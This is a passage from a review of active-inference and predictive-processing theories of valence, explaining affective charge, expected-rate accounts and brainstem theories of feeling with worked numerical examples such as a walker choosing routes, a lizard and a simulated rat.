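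On Van de Cruys's account, getting a joke at once brings intense pleasure because the sudden jump in error made the listener expect a slow recovery. Say the punchline raises error by 8 and understanding it lowers error by 8. The plain slope gives −8 and then +8, for a total of 0. Let r* be the reduction in error the listener expects after the punchline. If the listener expected no change before the punchline, the comparison gives −8 and then 8 − r*, for a total of −r*. The joke is therefore pleasant on balance only if r* is negative, meaning that the listener expected to become even more confused. Expecting a slow recovery makes r* positive, so it isn't enough to make the joke pleasant on balance, at least on this simple version of the formula.

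### Dark rooms, play and boredom

The dark-room problem is that surprise is lowest where nothing happens. *The Problems with Prediction* describes it as a cluster of related concerns, including why animals leave dark rooms and why exploring feels good.

The usual reply to the first is that surprise depends on what a system's model leads it to expect. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes uncertainty about states in general, H(S), from uncertainty under a particular model, H(S | m). People expect to be fed and hydrated, so a person who stayed in the room would soon be in a very surprising state. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* points out that a bat might not be. Kiverstein and colleagues accept this reply but find it incomplete, because it explains why someone would leave the room for a glass of water but not why they would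 leave it to play.

Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, made a similar point, noting that people dance, read poetry and ride rollercoasters, and sometimes seek surprise just for the thrill. Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020), in *Controlled Optimism*, replied that goals are high-precision predictions, some innate and others acquired from habit, parents or peers. Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, summarise the reply as the claim that agents tend to predict good outcomes, such as a full stomach, and then act to make them true.

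*The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent that likes dark rooms would also count as an optimist, since it expects to end up in its usual states. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue instead, in *Curious Inferences*, that minimising expected free energy (G) already favours curious actions, which lead the agent out of the dark room. Klein still doubts that predictive processing has a satisfying account of motivation.

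These replies mostly concern behaviour, but a theory of expected rates also explains how it would feel to be in the room. Once the occupant has nothing left to learn, r is zero. If the occupant expects a fall of 2 per hour, valence is −2. Van de Cruys concludes that no unchanging situation can satisfy an agent that expects some progress.

The same calculation applies to boredom. Kiverstein and colleagues imagine someone stuck in a concert hall during a boring symphony. The music may be so simple that the listener already predicts it, or so complex that the listener can't find any pattern. In both cases r is zero while r* is positive. They also describe a beginner in a large swimming class where most people can already do breaststroke. Every exercise is too hard, so the beginner doesn't improve and starts to find the idea of switching to another class attractive. In play and curiosity, by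 contrast, people look for errors they can expect to reduce. On Van de Cruys's account, a baby enjoys peek-a-boo until it has fully learned that hidden things still exist.

The comparison with expected progress also fits Van de Cruys's observation that people get no great pleasure from their habits but dislike having to skip them. A habit that reduces error exactly as expected produces zero valence, and interrupting it produces negative valence.

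One possible problem with this solution is that walking from a busy street into a dark room makes error fall very quickly, so by this account it should feel wonderful. Van de Cruys cites a similar worry from the roboticists Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, whose imagined robot stops trying to predict a leaf in the wind, stares at a white wall and is credited with enormous progress. The remedy is to compare errors only within one kind of input or activity, so that switching to an easier one doesn't count as learning.

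The other is that the occupant may get used to the room. If the expected rate moves halfway towards the actual rate every hour, as it did after each Portuguese lesson, the boredom shrinks from −2 to −1 to −0.5 and soon almost vanishes. Boredom lasts only if the expected rate stays above zero. It could do so if it were partly genetic, but neither Van de Cruys nor Kiverstein and colleagues say how high it would be.

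Most of the cited evidence concerns attention and choice. Rats preferred parts of a maze whose wall patterns were slightly more complex than those they had preferred before, and infants looked longest at moderately complex sequences. Monkeys worked for cues that told them which reward was coming, even though the cues could not change the reward. These findings fit the idea that animals like reducible uncertainty, but they don't show what the animals feel. A theory based on the rate of progress alone, without comparing it with expected progress, also predicts much the same behavior.

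A study by Schouppe and colleagues, which Van de Cruys also cites, comes closer to measuring feeling. It used the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour. Mismatched words were unpleasant at first, but responding to them correctly led to more positive affect than responding to matched words. This supports the view that resolving an error feels good, but it does not separate r from r − r*. Doing that would require giving people the same errors but different expectations, as in the Portuguese example.

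### Feeling as a forecast

In *Affective experience in the predictive mind*, Fernandez Velasco and Loev (2020) review two families of theories, one based on predictions about the body and the other on error dynamics. They find that the bodily theories don't explain what makes a feeling pleasant or unpleasant, and they use error dynamics to explain it.

They reject the simplest option, that error itself feels bad. Some error is always present, so every experience would be unpleasant to some degree. Adding a threshold below which error felt good would avoid this, but it would make the theory less simple.

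Fernandez Velasco and Loev's objection to Van de Cruys is about consciousness. They take from the philosopher Jakob Hohwy the standard predictive-processing view that people consciously experience their brains' best predictions and not the errors. Since valence is part of conscious experience and the rate at which error falls is not a prediction, they argue that this rate cannot be valence. They instead identify valence with the system's prediction of the rate, which they call Expected Rate. Its sign determines whether a feeling is good or bad, and its size determines how strong the feeling is. They suggest that the actual rate may be a kind of unconscious valence.

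Van de Cruys offers a possible answer to this objection by describing valence as information about how the system is forming its contents, rather than as another content. If this is right, a rule about which contents become conscious may not apply to valence. The objection also depends on Hohwy's view and on extending that view from perception to feeling.

Fernandez Velasco and Loev give the expected rate almost the opposite role from the one Kiverstein and colleagues give it. Kiverstein and colleagues treat it as the standard that progress has to beat, so a high expectation makes pleasure harder to get. Fernandez Velasco and Loev identify the pleasure with the high expectation itself. Before the first Portuguese lesson, the Spanish speaker expects a fall of 9 and the English speaker a fall of 3, so on their theory the Spanish speaker should feel better. After the lesson, Kiverstein and colleagues'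 measure, r − r*, gives the English speaker +7 and the Spanish speaker only +1. The two accounts differ less if a better-than-expected lesson also makes a learner expect more from the next one. They also differ less because Kiverstein and colleagues allow that merely recognising an opportunity for fast progress can feel good.

A forecast can also be wrong, so someone who mistakenly believes that a proof is about to make sense should feel good while learning nothing. Fernandez Velasco and Loev use forecasts over different periods to explain mixed feelings about music. A listener may expect to do badly at predicting the next few notes but expect to grasp the structure of the whole piece soon, so the moment is unpleasant in one way and pleasant in another.

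They add an account of what feelings are about. If someone meets a bear, the bear is the most likely cause of the expected change in the rate, so the fear is about the bear. The danger is the system's model of how the bear will affect the rate. When the system can't identify a particular cause, the feeling is a mood, such as elation or anxiety, which seems to be about the world in general.

Jiang (2025), in *Valence Computation*, disputes the whole approach, arguing that valence depends on more than prediction error. The system must connect its situation to a model of itself, built from knowledge of its past experiences and attitudes, and judge what the situation means for that self. This judgement could explain why two people who learn equally fast care differently about their learning, although the self-model need not represent what the system can do.

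### Whose progress does the system expect?

For Kiverstein and colleagues, the expected progress is in the agent's own skilled activity. They are concerned with errors in predicting "the temporally-extended sensory consequences of action". They equate these errors with expected free energy, so a system without policies could not make them. How fast an agent expects to reduce error depends on its skills, as with the beginner in the swimming class.

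They also make action part of the feeling. They describe the rate of change as "the changes felt in the skilled body" and say that valence belongs to relevant affordances, the opportunities for action that matter to an agent. An apple looks inviting to a hungry person until a bite shows that it is rotten. Good and bad feelings are states of readiness to approach or avoid such things. These feelings also help the agent decide how far to trust its policies. When error falls more slowly than expected, the agent should become less confident in what it is doing.

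A person can be ready to act without moving. The bored concertgoer stays seated, but part of the boredom is "a drive to get up out of your seat and leave". Kiverstein and colleagues also extend their account to people who are unusually good at forecasting elections and wars, predicting that they succeed by attending to feelings about how their errors are changing. Someone solving a puzzle in an armchair could therefore have the relevant expectations. But a system with no body to make ready and no opportunities to act on could not have valence in their sense, even if its errors fell much faster than it had predicted.

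Van de Cruys requires much less. He writes that "emotions can emerge from any processing, not just that about the body". Some theorists treat arousal and the urge to act as partial causes of emotion, but he writes that "we would put them at the output side". Action still matters in some of his examples. People judge whether they can cope with something new partly by predicting the results of their own actions, and this judgment affects whether they find it interesting. But he regards actions as one more kind of prediction, with their own expected rates. He says people may learn expected rates in general through the same machinery as any other prediction, and this machinery can learn without action, for example from sounds on a radio.

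Fernandez Velasco and Loev explicitly disagree with Kiverstein and colleagues about affordances. They think valence lies in the predicted rate and becomes attached to opportunities for action only afterwards, when the system learns which things go with which changes. They ask, "What is the affordance of pleasant relaxation or simple joy or happiness?" Relaxation, unlike fear, comes with no obvious push to do something. In their theory, feelings usually make some actions more likely, and their model of danger is also a policy for dealing with it. But feelings have these effects once they have an object, and a mood can be pleasant without one.

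The puzzle-solver is an intermediate case, since trying out an idea or searching one's memory is a mental action. Fernández Velasco and Loev (2024), in *Metacognitive Feelings*, apply Expected Rate to feelings about one's own thinking. A quiz contestant, for example, may press the buzzer because of a feeling of knowing, before the answer comes to mind. They say that the system uses bodily changes as cues to how well a mental process is going, and that the resulting feelings include policies for "bodily action, mental action, and interoceptive changes". So the contestant's feeling involves several kinds of action, but the theory still identifies its pleasantness with the predicted rate.

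A system can have an expected rate without any actions, even mental ones. For example, a filter might estimate the constant temperature of a sealed box from readings whose noise has a variance of 4. If it starts with no prior information about the temperature, it can calculate in advance how its errors should shrink, and the calculation doesn't represent anything the filter might do. After n readings, the expected squared error in predicting the next one is 4 + 4/n, or 8, 6, 5.3 and 5 for the first four values of n. The filter could compare the expected falls of 2, 0.7 and 0.3 with the actual falls.

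Fernandez Velasco and Loev's own argument supports this. They point out that any system that estimates precision already has an implicit expectation about how fast its errors will fall, because precision helps to determine how fast it learns. They quote Perrykkad and Hohwy, who tie this expectation to the data that creatures "choose to sample", which does involve action. But choosing the data only changes the expected rate, and the filter has an expected rate for whatever readings arrive.

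## How could feeling good be confidence in one's own plans?

The filter in the sealed box can compare its progress with the progress it expected, but it has no plans. *Deeply Felt Affect*, by Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), explains valence in terms of plans. In their model, an agent feels good when it becomes more confident in its action model, which is its predictions of what each policy would lead to, and feels bad when it becomes less confident. They call this confidence "subjective fitness" because it is the agent's own estimate of how well its model suits its situation.

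Everyday experience gives the idea some support. A commuter whose train has always run on time sets off without worrying. Once the trains become erratic, setting off is unpleasant, even on days when the train comes. In the mechanism Bauermeister (2022) describes in *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition*, an agent trusts its action model more, and gives it more weight relative to habit, when its actions keep leading to outcomes that it both expects and prefers.

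### From two routes to one number

The model starts from expected free energy, G, where lower is better. Suppose a walker can reach a station through a park (G = 1) or along a main road (G = 3). Before any new evidence arrives, the walker's beliefs about which route they are taking form the policy prior:

π<sub>0</sub> ∝ E × e<sup>−γG</sup>

E stands for habit, the tendency to follow a policy regardless of its score. The precision γ is the walker's confidence in the action model. If the walker has no habit favoring either policy and γ is 1, the probability is 0.88 for the park and 0.12 for the road.

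Then the walker looks around. An agent in this framework infers what it is doing partly from what it senses, so each policy has its own variational free energy, F, which is higher the worse that policy accounts for the inputs. Adding F gives the policy posterior:

π ∝ E × e<sup>−γG − F</sup>

If the walker sees trees, the inputs fit the park slightly better than the road, say F = (0, 1). If the walker sees shopfronts, the inputs fit the road much better, say F = (3, 0), and the walker has probably taken a wrong turn.

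Affective charge, AC, compares the two sets of beliefs, using G as the measure:

AC = (π<sub>0</sub> − π) · G

The dot means the walker multiplies each route's change in probability by that route's G and adds the results. This equals the average G under the prior minus the average G under the posterior. The text and captions of *Deeply Felt Affect* are inconsistent about the sign, so stating the rule in words is safer. Affective charge is positive when the evidence shifts belief towards better policies, which lowers the average G.

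| | Park (G = 1) | Main road (G = 3) | Average G | AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before looking | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.238 | |
| After seeing trees | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.095 | +0.14 |
| After seeing shopfronts | 0.27 | 0.73 | 2.462 | −1.22 |

The charge then changes the walker's confidence. The model subtracts AC from β, the inverse of γ. The trees lower β from 1 to 0.86, which raises γ to 1.17, while the shopfronts raise β to 2.22, which lowers γ to 0.45. The next time the walker faces the same choice, the park's prior probability will be 0.91 after the good experience and 0.71 after the bad one.

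These figures come from a first pass that holds the policy beliefs fixed. In the full scheme, the new precision changes the policy beliefs, which change the charge, and the calculation repeats until the values stop changing.

Hesp and colleagues say that affective charge gives a sign to otherwise unsigned differences between predictions and outcomes. In the walker's case, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy beliefs before and after looking is 0.03 for the trees and 1.01 for the shopfronts. Both numbers are positive, and they measure how much the walker's beliefs changed but not whether the change was welcome. G provides that information because it ranks the routes.

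The pleasure fades with repetition, because a walker who is already nearly certain of a good plan has little confidence left to gain. If the walker carries the new precision forward and sees the same evidence twice more, the three charges are +0.14, +0.11 and +0.08.

### What the charge ignores

Suppose it rains heavily on both routes, and the walker expected rain on neither. F rises by 5 for each, from (0, 1) to (5, 6). The charge is still +0.14, because the rain gives the walker no new reason to prefer either route. Joffily and Coricelli, who identify positive valence with falling free energy, would count the rain as unpleasant.

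Similarly, if the station moves much further away and the G scores change from (1, 3) to (11, 13), the charge doesn't change. The probabilities in π<sub>0</sub> and π both add up to 1, so any amount added to every policy's G cancels out. Affective charge therefore depends on how the policies compare with one another, not on how good or bad they are overall, so a prisoner who becomes surer which of several terrible options is the least terrible has a positive charge.

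This account seems partly right, since people do sometimes feel relief when they finally know what to do about bad news. But it explains toothache poorly. Someone with a dentist appointment tomorrow may have no doubt about the plan, and another hour of throbbing may fit every available plan equally well. The charge would then be zero even though the tooth still hurt.

Hesp and colleagues could reply that pain usually interrupts a person's plans and casts doubt on whether they can keep their body in the state they prefer. This may explain some of the distress that accompanies pain, but it makes the unpleasantness of the ache itself depend on doubts about what to do. In Balduzzi's rival theory, which needs no generative model, bodily signals affect valence directly, so the same loss of energy feels bad if an internal signal conveys it but not if something blocks the signal.

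### With only one plan, the charge is always zero

If the walker knows only one route, that route has a probability of 1 before and after any evidence. Affective charge is then (1 − 1) × G, which is zero for any value of G. It stays at zero whether the route turns out to be pleasant or flooded, and whether the walker's predictions get better or worse. If the walker has no policies at all, the sum has no terms, so the charge is again zero.

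A non-zero charge requires at least two policies that differ in G, and evidence that favours one of them. If the policies have the same G, moving belief from one to the other leaves the average G unchanged. If the inputs fit them equally well, belief does not move. A system that only watches, and whose model attributes none of its inputs to its own choices, never gets evidence that favours one policy over another.

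Hesp and colleagues write that valence is "linked inextricably to action". However, the formula contains no term for movement, only beliefs about policies and a score for each policy, and they stress that the policies may be mental.

*Sophisticated Affective Inference* (Hesp, Tschantz and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier simulation of an agent whose affective states change as a result of what it imagines. The agent searches through a tree of possible futures and considers how each outcome would change its later beliefs. It can go over a situation until unlikely but frightening outcomes come up, and some parameter settings produce what the paper calls imagination-induced anxiety. The agent doesn't have to act to feel worse, but it still has an action model, because the futures it imagines branch according to what it might do.

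*Consciousness in active inference* makes the stronger claim that estimating the precision of the action model at several levels of the hierarchy underpins consciousness itself. If so, a system without an action model would lack all experience, not just pleasure. Affective charge could be the right account of valence even if consciousness had some other basis.

### From a moment's charge to a lasting state

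Affective charge appears when evidence arrives and can vanish a moment later. People also feel good or bad for longer periods, so Hesp and colleagues add a second level to the model. This level contains a hidden state, valence, which is either positive or negative and changes more slowly than the states below it. At the end of each trial, the agent uses affective charge as evidence about this state, so a positive charge makes positive valence more probable and a negative charge makes it less probable.

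The agent then carries its belief about its valence into the next trial, where it sets the starting precision. An agent that thinks it is probably in the positive state begins confidently and follows its scores closely, while one that thinks it is probably in the negative state begins with lower precision and so spreads its belief over more policies. In this model, the agent infers its own valence much as it infers where it is.

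Hesp and colleagues tested the design on a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze like the one van Oostrum and colleagues use, but with food on one side and the risk of a shock on the other. In each trial, the rat could visit the cue first or go straight to one arm. The food was on the left for the first 32 trials and on the right for the last 32, and the rat had no warning of the switch.

| Stage | Rat's beliefs before each trial | Inferred valence |
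|---|---|---|
| Early trials, food on the left | Unsure; favours checking the cue | Negative |
| Later trials, food on the left | Sure; favours the shortcut | Positive |
| Early trials, food on the right | Unsure again; back to checking the cue | Negative |
| Later trials, food on the right | Sure; favours the new shortcut | Positive |

On trial 33, the rat got a shock it had thought very unlikely. This was the only trial after which its beliefs didn't settle on the best policy. In its other "anxious" trials, the rat worked out the right thing to do by the end, so its negative valence reflected doubt beforehand rather than poor results. "Anxious" might be too strong a word for a person who got the food each time but had to check a sign first.

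Hesp and colleagues also compared this rat with a lesioned version that lacked the higher-level valence states. The intact rat can use its recent record to set its confidence before a trial begins, but the lesioned rat cannot. With the walker's scores of 1 and 3, for instance, an agent that always starts at a precision of 1 gives the better plan a probability of 0.88. An agent that adjusts its starting precision might start at 2 after a run of successes and give that plan 0.98, or start at 0.5 after a run of failures and give it 0.73.

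The comparison shows that carrying confidence over from one trial to the next is useful. Whether the lesioned rat has lost its valence depends on which quantity counts as valence. The rat still updates the precision of its action model within a trial, and affective charge is the name for that update. It has lost only the inference that summarizes those updates as a state. Joffily and Coricelli said that an agent can have valence without representing it, and a defender of affective charge could say the same about the lesioned rat. Hesp and colleagues lean towards the view that the rat has lost its valence, since in their formulation agents infer their valence state.

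Bauermeister's thesis uses the same two-level design for a different task. The simulated agent can look at a mirror, a wall or a video of someone else's face, and it prefers to find itself smiling or neutral. In one run the agent is sad but only faintly aware of it. It goes to the mirror, unexpectedly sees itself frown, and its valence drops. The frown affects valence only through the agent's confidence in its policies. The run can't show that real embarrassment works this way, because Bauermeister chose the rule linking valence to mood and calls its thresholds arbitrary.

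### What the higher level does with no evidence

The second level has a consequence for systems whose charge is always zero. In the published model, the positive state turns negative with a probability of 0.2 from one trial to the next, and the negative state turns positive with a probability of 0.3. Let p be the agent's belief that its valence is positive. If the charge is zero, the trial provides no evidence in either direction, and only these transitions change the belief:

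p<sub>next</sub> = 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

The belief stops changing when p = 0.6. If an agent starts out certain it feels good, p falls from 1 to 0.80, 0.70 and 0.65, and if it starts out certain it feels bad, p rises from 0 to 0.30, 0.45 and 0.53. The distance from 0.6 halves on every trial in both cases.

This drift helps the model explain lasting contentment, which the slope of free energy could not. A rat that ends a successful trial with a belief of 0.95 starts the next at 0.775. Because its confidence has dropped, another success can raise it again and produce another positive charge. A series of successes can therefore keep valence positive, while a series of uneventful trials lets the belief fall to 0.6.

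If valence is the belief at the second level, the drift also seems to give a mild good feeling to a system that has no policies at all. Its belief in the positive state would settle at 0.6 and stay there, with nothing going well for it. The 0.6 comes entirely from two numbers that Hesp and colleagues chose. The belief would settle at 0.4 if they had exchanged the numbers, and would rise to 1 if they had made the positive state permanent. A designer could therefore make the system certain of feeling good by editing a small table.

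The theory itself gives a reason to reject this result. The higher-level state matters because it sets the expected precision of an action model. Without an action model, there is no precision to set, and "positive valence" is only a label on one of two states. For an agent that has an action model but receives no news, the belief of 0.6 does correspond to a degree of confidence, so the theory could imply that quiet periods feel slightly good. But nothing in the theory independently justifies a resting level of 0.6.

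All of this is still a simulation. Hesp and colleagues claim that the model has face validity, and they say the next step is to fit it to behaviour and brain responses.

### Better than expected

Pattisapu and colleagues, in *Free Energy in a Circumplex Model of Emotion*, keep preferences but drop the comparison of policies. They define valence as the utility an agent gets minus the utility it expected:

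V = ln p(o | C) − E<sub>q</sub>(ln p(o | C))

C holds the agent's preferences over outcomes, so an outcome has high utility if C gives it a high probability. The second term is the average utility of the outcomes the agent predicted. This resembles the reward prediction errors found in dopamine signals.

For the lizard, C gives warm skin a probability of 0.9. It predicted warm skin with a probability of 0.35 if it stayed put and 0.86 if it crawled into the sun, so the formula gives four valences:

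| What the lizard did | Valence if its skin feels warm | Valence if its skin feels cold |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed put | +1.43 | −0.77 |
| Crawled to the sunny spot | +0.31 | −1.89 |

The lizard feels best when it stays where it is and the sun unexpectedly comes out. Although it did nothing to cause this, its pleasure is more than four times as great as when it makes the trip and finds the warmth it expected. Likewise, the cold feels worse after a trip than after staying put.

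When an agent's forecasts are accurate, its valences average zero. The lizard that stays put gets +1.43 on 35% of occasions and −0.77 on the other 65%, which cancel out. By this formula, a system can feel good on balance only if it keeps underestimating how well things will turn out. Affective charge doesn't have to average zero when forecasts of outcomes are accurate, although the theory does imply that other pleasures fade.

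Pattisapu and colleagues say that their approach, unlike that of Hesp and colleagues, "does not directly invoke policy selection". Their expected utility is conditional on the policy the agent is following, but the formula doesn't compare that policy with any other. A lizard with only one policy, or only a rule for how the weather changes, could still predict how warm its skin would be and do better or worse than predicted. With a single policy, valence as Pattisapu and colleagues define it can still take any of the four values in the table, whereas affective charge is always zero.

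The formula does require C. In the simulations, C also enters expected free energy and so guides what the agent does, which is a reason to call it a set of preferences. In a system that never chooses, C would only determine valence. Someone who thinks preferences must guide choice would then say that C was just a list of outcomes with numbers attached. If preferences are prior expectations, as Friston and colleagues read them, the passive system could still have them, but a preference would then not need to influence anything the system does.

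To test the formula, Pattisapu and colleagues simulated an agent looking for a lost object on a network of connected locations. The agent preferred to see the object and had a 95% chance of seeing it when at the object's location. They also defined arousal as the entropy of the agent's beliefs, and plotted valence and arousal on a standard circular chart to identify the agent's emotion.

| Where the object is | What the agent believes at the start | Emotions in order |
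|---|---|---|
| Present | No idea where | Alert, then calm |
| Present | The right place | Calm throughout |
| Present | The wrong place | Calm, angry, less and less alert, relaxed, calm |
| Absent | Perhaps not here at all | Alert, then calm |
| Absent | Definitely here somewhere | Alert, then switching between anger and depression |

The last two agents face the same empty network, but only the one that can accept the object's absence ends up at peace. For the other, every empty location contradicts a belief it cannot revise. The sequences are recognisable, but Pattisapu and colleagues did not compare them with human data. Like Hesp and colleagues, they rely on face validity. Some of the match comes from the chart, which assigns an emotion word to any pair of numbers.

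### A driver's changing outlook

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, extended this definition to an agent that plans several steps ahead. They calculate valence by comparing how good the agent's future looks now with how good it looked under its last five plans. Most of the "actual" value is therefore a forecast, so the driver can feel worse before anything bad happens.

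They ran 128 simulations in each of two scenarios. The driver met an oncoming car at 40 miles per hour in one and a car arriving from a side road in the other. The other car broke the rules in half of the runs.

When the oncoming car drifted into the driver's lane, arousal rose and valence fell. In one example, the drift began after about 0.8 seconds and the driver didn't brake and swerve until 3.4 seconds, so valence was falling well before the driver changed plans. When the oncoming car stayed in its lane, valence became positive as the car got close, because a collision no longer looked possible. At the junction, valence stayed neutral when a car gave way as expected.

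In the junction runs that ended in a crash, valence oddly rose slightly just beforehand. The driver had expected a fast impact and was now heading for a slow one, so the outlook had improved. Schumann and colleagues defend the rise on these grounds, but it shows how little it matters in this kind of theory whether a situation is good or bad in absolute terms. They also acknowledge that a driver stuck in a jam soon predicts the jam perfectly and so has neutral valence, whereas a real driver who had expected a clear road might still be annoyed.

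This model falls between the other two because it needs a plan but not rival plans. Both sides of the comparison add up the value of states along a planned path. Schumann and colleagues calculate the actual value using only the policy currently in effect, so that policies the driver merely considers can't change how the driver feels. In the model of Hesp and colleagues, by contrast, an alternative that the agent never carries out still affects the charge. Schumann and colleagues found that their results fit earlier reports of anger at rule-breaking drivers, but they didn't directly compare their results with human data either.

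### When other people are involved

Two further models apply these ideas to social life. *Geometric Hyperscanning of Affect under Active Inference* concerns two people who model each other while they interact. It measures valence from errors in a person's self-model and adds a fraction of the valence remembered from similar situations. Valence then acts as a prior over policies, which makes people more likely to continue an interaction that feels good and to repair or leave one that does not. Hesp and colleagues, by contrast, derive valence from beliefs about policies.

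The paper proposes to detect breakdowns and repairs in such interactions by recording both people's brains with EEG and measuring changes in the shape of the network that connects them. It reports no simulations or recordings, so the proposal is untested.

Shah and Pashea (2026), in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference*, did run simulations. Their agent repeatedly decides how much to invest with each of four partners, who may cooperate or keep the money. It has a separate estimate of how far to trust its model of each partner. They keep the name "affective charge" but calculate it differently:

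φ = α ln(p / 0.5)

Here p is the probability the agent gave to what its partner actually did, and α sets how strongly the agent reacts. The charge is positive when the agent predicted its partner better than a coin toss would have. With α at 1, the charge is +0.59 when p is 0.9 and −0.92 when p is 0.2.

This formula does not include policies, so an observer who watched the partners and never invested anything could calculate the charge. A higher charge then affects action by raising the precision with which the agent chooses its investments.

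Shah and Pashea separated the two stages by running a version of the agent whose confidence in its partners varied as usual but could not affect its choices. Its confidence moved about as much as the full agent's, but its choices were less decisive. The entropy of its beliefs about policies was 0.77 higher, out of a maximum of about 8.55. The confidence signal can therefore exist without affecting action, although it then has no use.

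The signal also tracks how predictable a partner is more closely than how much the agent earns. Across the simulations, an agent's confidence in a partner had a partial correlation of −0.66 with how surprising the partner was, and 0.09 with the agent's earnings. This follows from the formula. For example, one simulated partner, an exploiter, cooperates 70% of the time while it trusts the agent and 10% of the time once it turns hostile. An agent that knows these rates gets an average charge of 0.08 before the exploiter turns hostile and 0.37 afterwards, because near-constant betrayal is easier to predict.

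Shah and Pashea use "affective precision" to mean an agent's confidence in acting on its model of a partner, and explicitly distinguish it from felt valence. If it were an account of pleasure, it would absurdly imply that people generally enjoy being cheated more as the cheating becomes more regular. Affective charge in the original model avoids this result because it weights each change in belief by G, which includes the agent's preferences.

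## How do brainstem theories derive feeling from free energy?

Affective charge explains hunger and toothache poorly, since both feel bad whatever a person plans to do. Solms and Friston (2018) start from feelings like these in *How and Why Consciousness Arises* and propose that a need feels worse as an animal becomes less certain of meeting it, and better as the animal becomes more certain. They also claim that such feelings arise in the upper brainstem, a region beneath the cortex that people share with fish and other vertebrates.

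*The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* (Solms, 2019) restated the argument for psychologists, and Solms's book *The Hidden Spring* (2021) gives it at length. Unlike the theories covered so far, this one tries to explain why there is any experience at all. Solms thinks researchers made this question harder than necessary by starting with vision. Brains can process sights and memories unconsciously, so explaining how vision works doesn't explain why anyone experiences seeing. But an unfelt feeling seems to him a contradiction, so he expects that explaining what feelings do will also explain why experience exists.

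Saying that nothing unconscious counts as a feeling may only settle how to use the word "feeling". A critic can still ask whether the process Solms describes is a feeling or an unconscious state that does the same job. Solms concedes that an unconscious signal could conceivably have done that job, but replies that vertebrates evolved feelings instead, just as many animals evolved legs although there are other ways to move.

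### From staying alive to feeling

Solms and Friston start from homeostasis, which keeps the body within the limits it can survive. Human core temperature, for example, has to stay between about 36.5 and 37.5 °C. They treat this range as a prior preference, so a fever or a chill is a prediction error and raises free energy. The brain has no direct access to the body's temperature and must infer it from signals, so the theory treats the stomach and lungs as being as external to the nervous system as the weather.

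None of this requires feeling. A thermostat also corrects errors, and Solms does not believe that thermostats are conscious, or even that all living things are. People do not feel their bodies regulating their blood pressure, so dangerously high pressure can go unnoticed.

But a reflex like sweating cools a person only up to a point, after which the person has to find shade. Most needs eventually require action like this, and the needs then compete because an animal can't, for example, eat and sleep at the same time.

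The animal can't add its needs together, either. In *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026) imagine an animal in a burning building that is overheating at 8 out of 10 and suffocating at 8 out of 10. If it tracked only the total, 16 out of 20, it could lower that total by avoiding the flames while ignoring the lack of oxygen, and it would suffocate. It must therefore track each need separately. Solms and colleagues suggest that this is why hunger and thirst differ in kind and not only in strength. That is a large step, since a car also tracks its fuel and engine temperature separately, and few people would conclude that the two feel different to the car.

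The brain then has to rank the needs, and the ranking depends on the situation. Someone with a full bladder may not notice it until a long lecture ends and relief becomes possible, unless the need becomes acute first. Solms places this ranking in the midbrain, the top part of the brainstem. The person feels the need that ranks highest, while reflexes and habits handle the others.

Feeling becomes useful when those reflexes and habits fail. In a smoke-filled building, ordinary breathing doesn't help, and the animal has no instinct for finding the way out. If it feels its suffocation getting worse in one corridor and easing in the next, it can tell whether its choices are working before it is too late. It can also learn from the result, and once a reliable response becomes automatic, the feeling is no longer necessary.

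### Precision as felt uncertainty

Solms and Friston put the theory into equations for prediction error and its precision. For a single need, the equations are:

e = φ(M) − ψ(Q)

F = ½(ωe² − ln ω)

M is what the system does, and φ(M) is the sensory input that results. Q is the system's estimate of the hidden state, such as its body temperature, and ψ(Q) is the input it predicts from that estimate. The precision of the error e is ω. The system can lower F by changing any of the three quantities M, Q and ω:

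dM/dt = −∂F/∂M

dQ/dt = −∂F/∂Q

dω/dt = −∂F/∂ω = ½(1/ω − e²)

Solms associates the first equation with action, the second with perception and the third with affect. In the third, 1/ω is the variance, or the squared error the system expects. Precision rises when the actual squared error is smaller than expected and falls when it is larger. Rising precision means falling uncertainty, which Solms identifies with pleasure. He identifies rising uncertainty with unpleasure.

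Suppose a lizard predicts a body temperature of 35 °C, and each error e in the table lasts long enough for the precision to settle at 1/e².

| What happens | Error (°C) | ω at first | Initial rate of change of ω | ω after settling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deviation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The lizard gets colder | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.25 |
| It stays just as cold | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| It warms up | 1 | 0.25 | +1.5 | 1 |
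| It warms up further | 0.5 | 1 | +0.38 | 4 |

If pleasure is rising precision, the lizard feels bad while it is getting colder, feels good while it is warming up, and feels nothing in the third row, although it is still too cold. Constant pain posed the same problem for Joffily and Coricelli's slope of free energy. Solms and Friston say that the quality of a feeling changes only when the size of the errors changes. But they also say that affect signals a continuing need and stops only when the body returns to its settling point, the value it is trying to maintain. By the second claim, the lizard in the third row should still feel cold.

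Solms and Friston sometimes equate affect with ω itself instead of its rate of change. Then the lizard would feel worse when ω was 0.25 than when it was 1 for as long as the cold lasted, which fits chronic pain better. But a lizard at exactly the right temperature would have very high precision and should feel very good. Solms and Friston say instead that affect disappears at that point.

The rate of change also causes a problem when there is no error. The equation becomes dω/dt = 1/(2ω), so precision keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The rate is 0.5 when ω is 1 and only 0.05 when ω is 10. Perfect prediction would therefore bring a pleasure that kept fading but never ended. Solms says that no living thing could reach this state, because its body and surroundings are always changing.

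Another difficulty is that once ω has settled at 1/e², larger errors produce a weaker push to act. In the first equation, the push is proportional to ωe, which is now 1/e, so errors of 1, 2 and 4 give pushes of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A lizard governed by these equations alone would make less effort to get warm as it got colder.

Solms and Friston can avoid this because they give every signal and every level of the brain's hierarchy its own precision. Experience cannot override the body's basic expectations, so the precision of those expectations could stay high and keep a need urgent while the precision of another signal fell and made the need unpleasant. But this explanation depends on which precision is the feeling, and the three equations don't specify that.

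### Which parts of the brain do what

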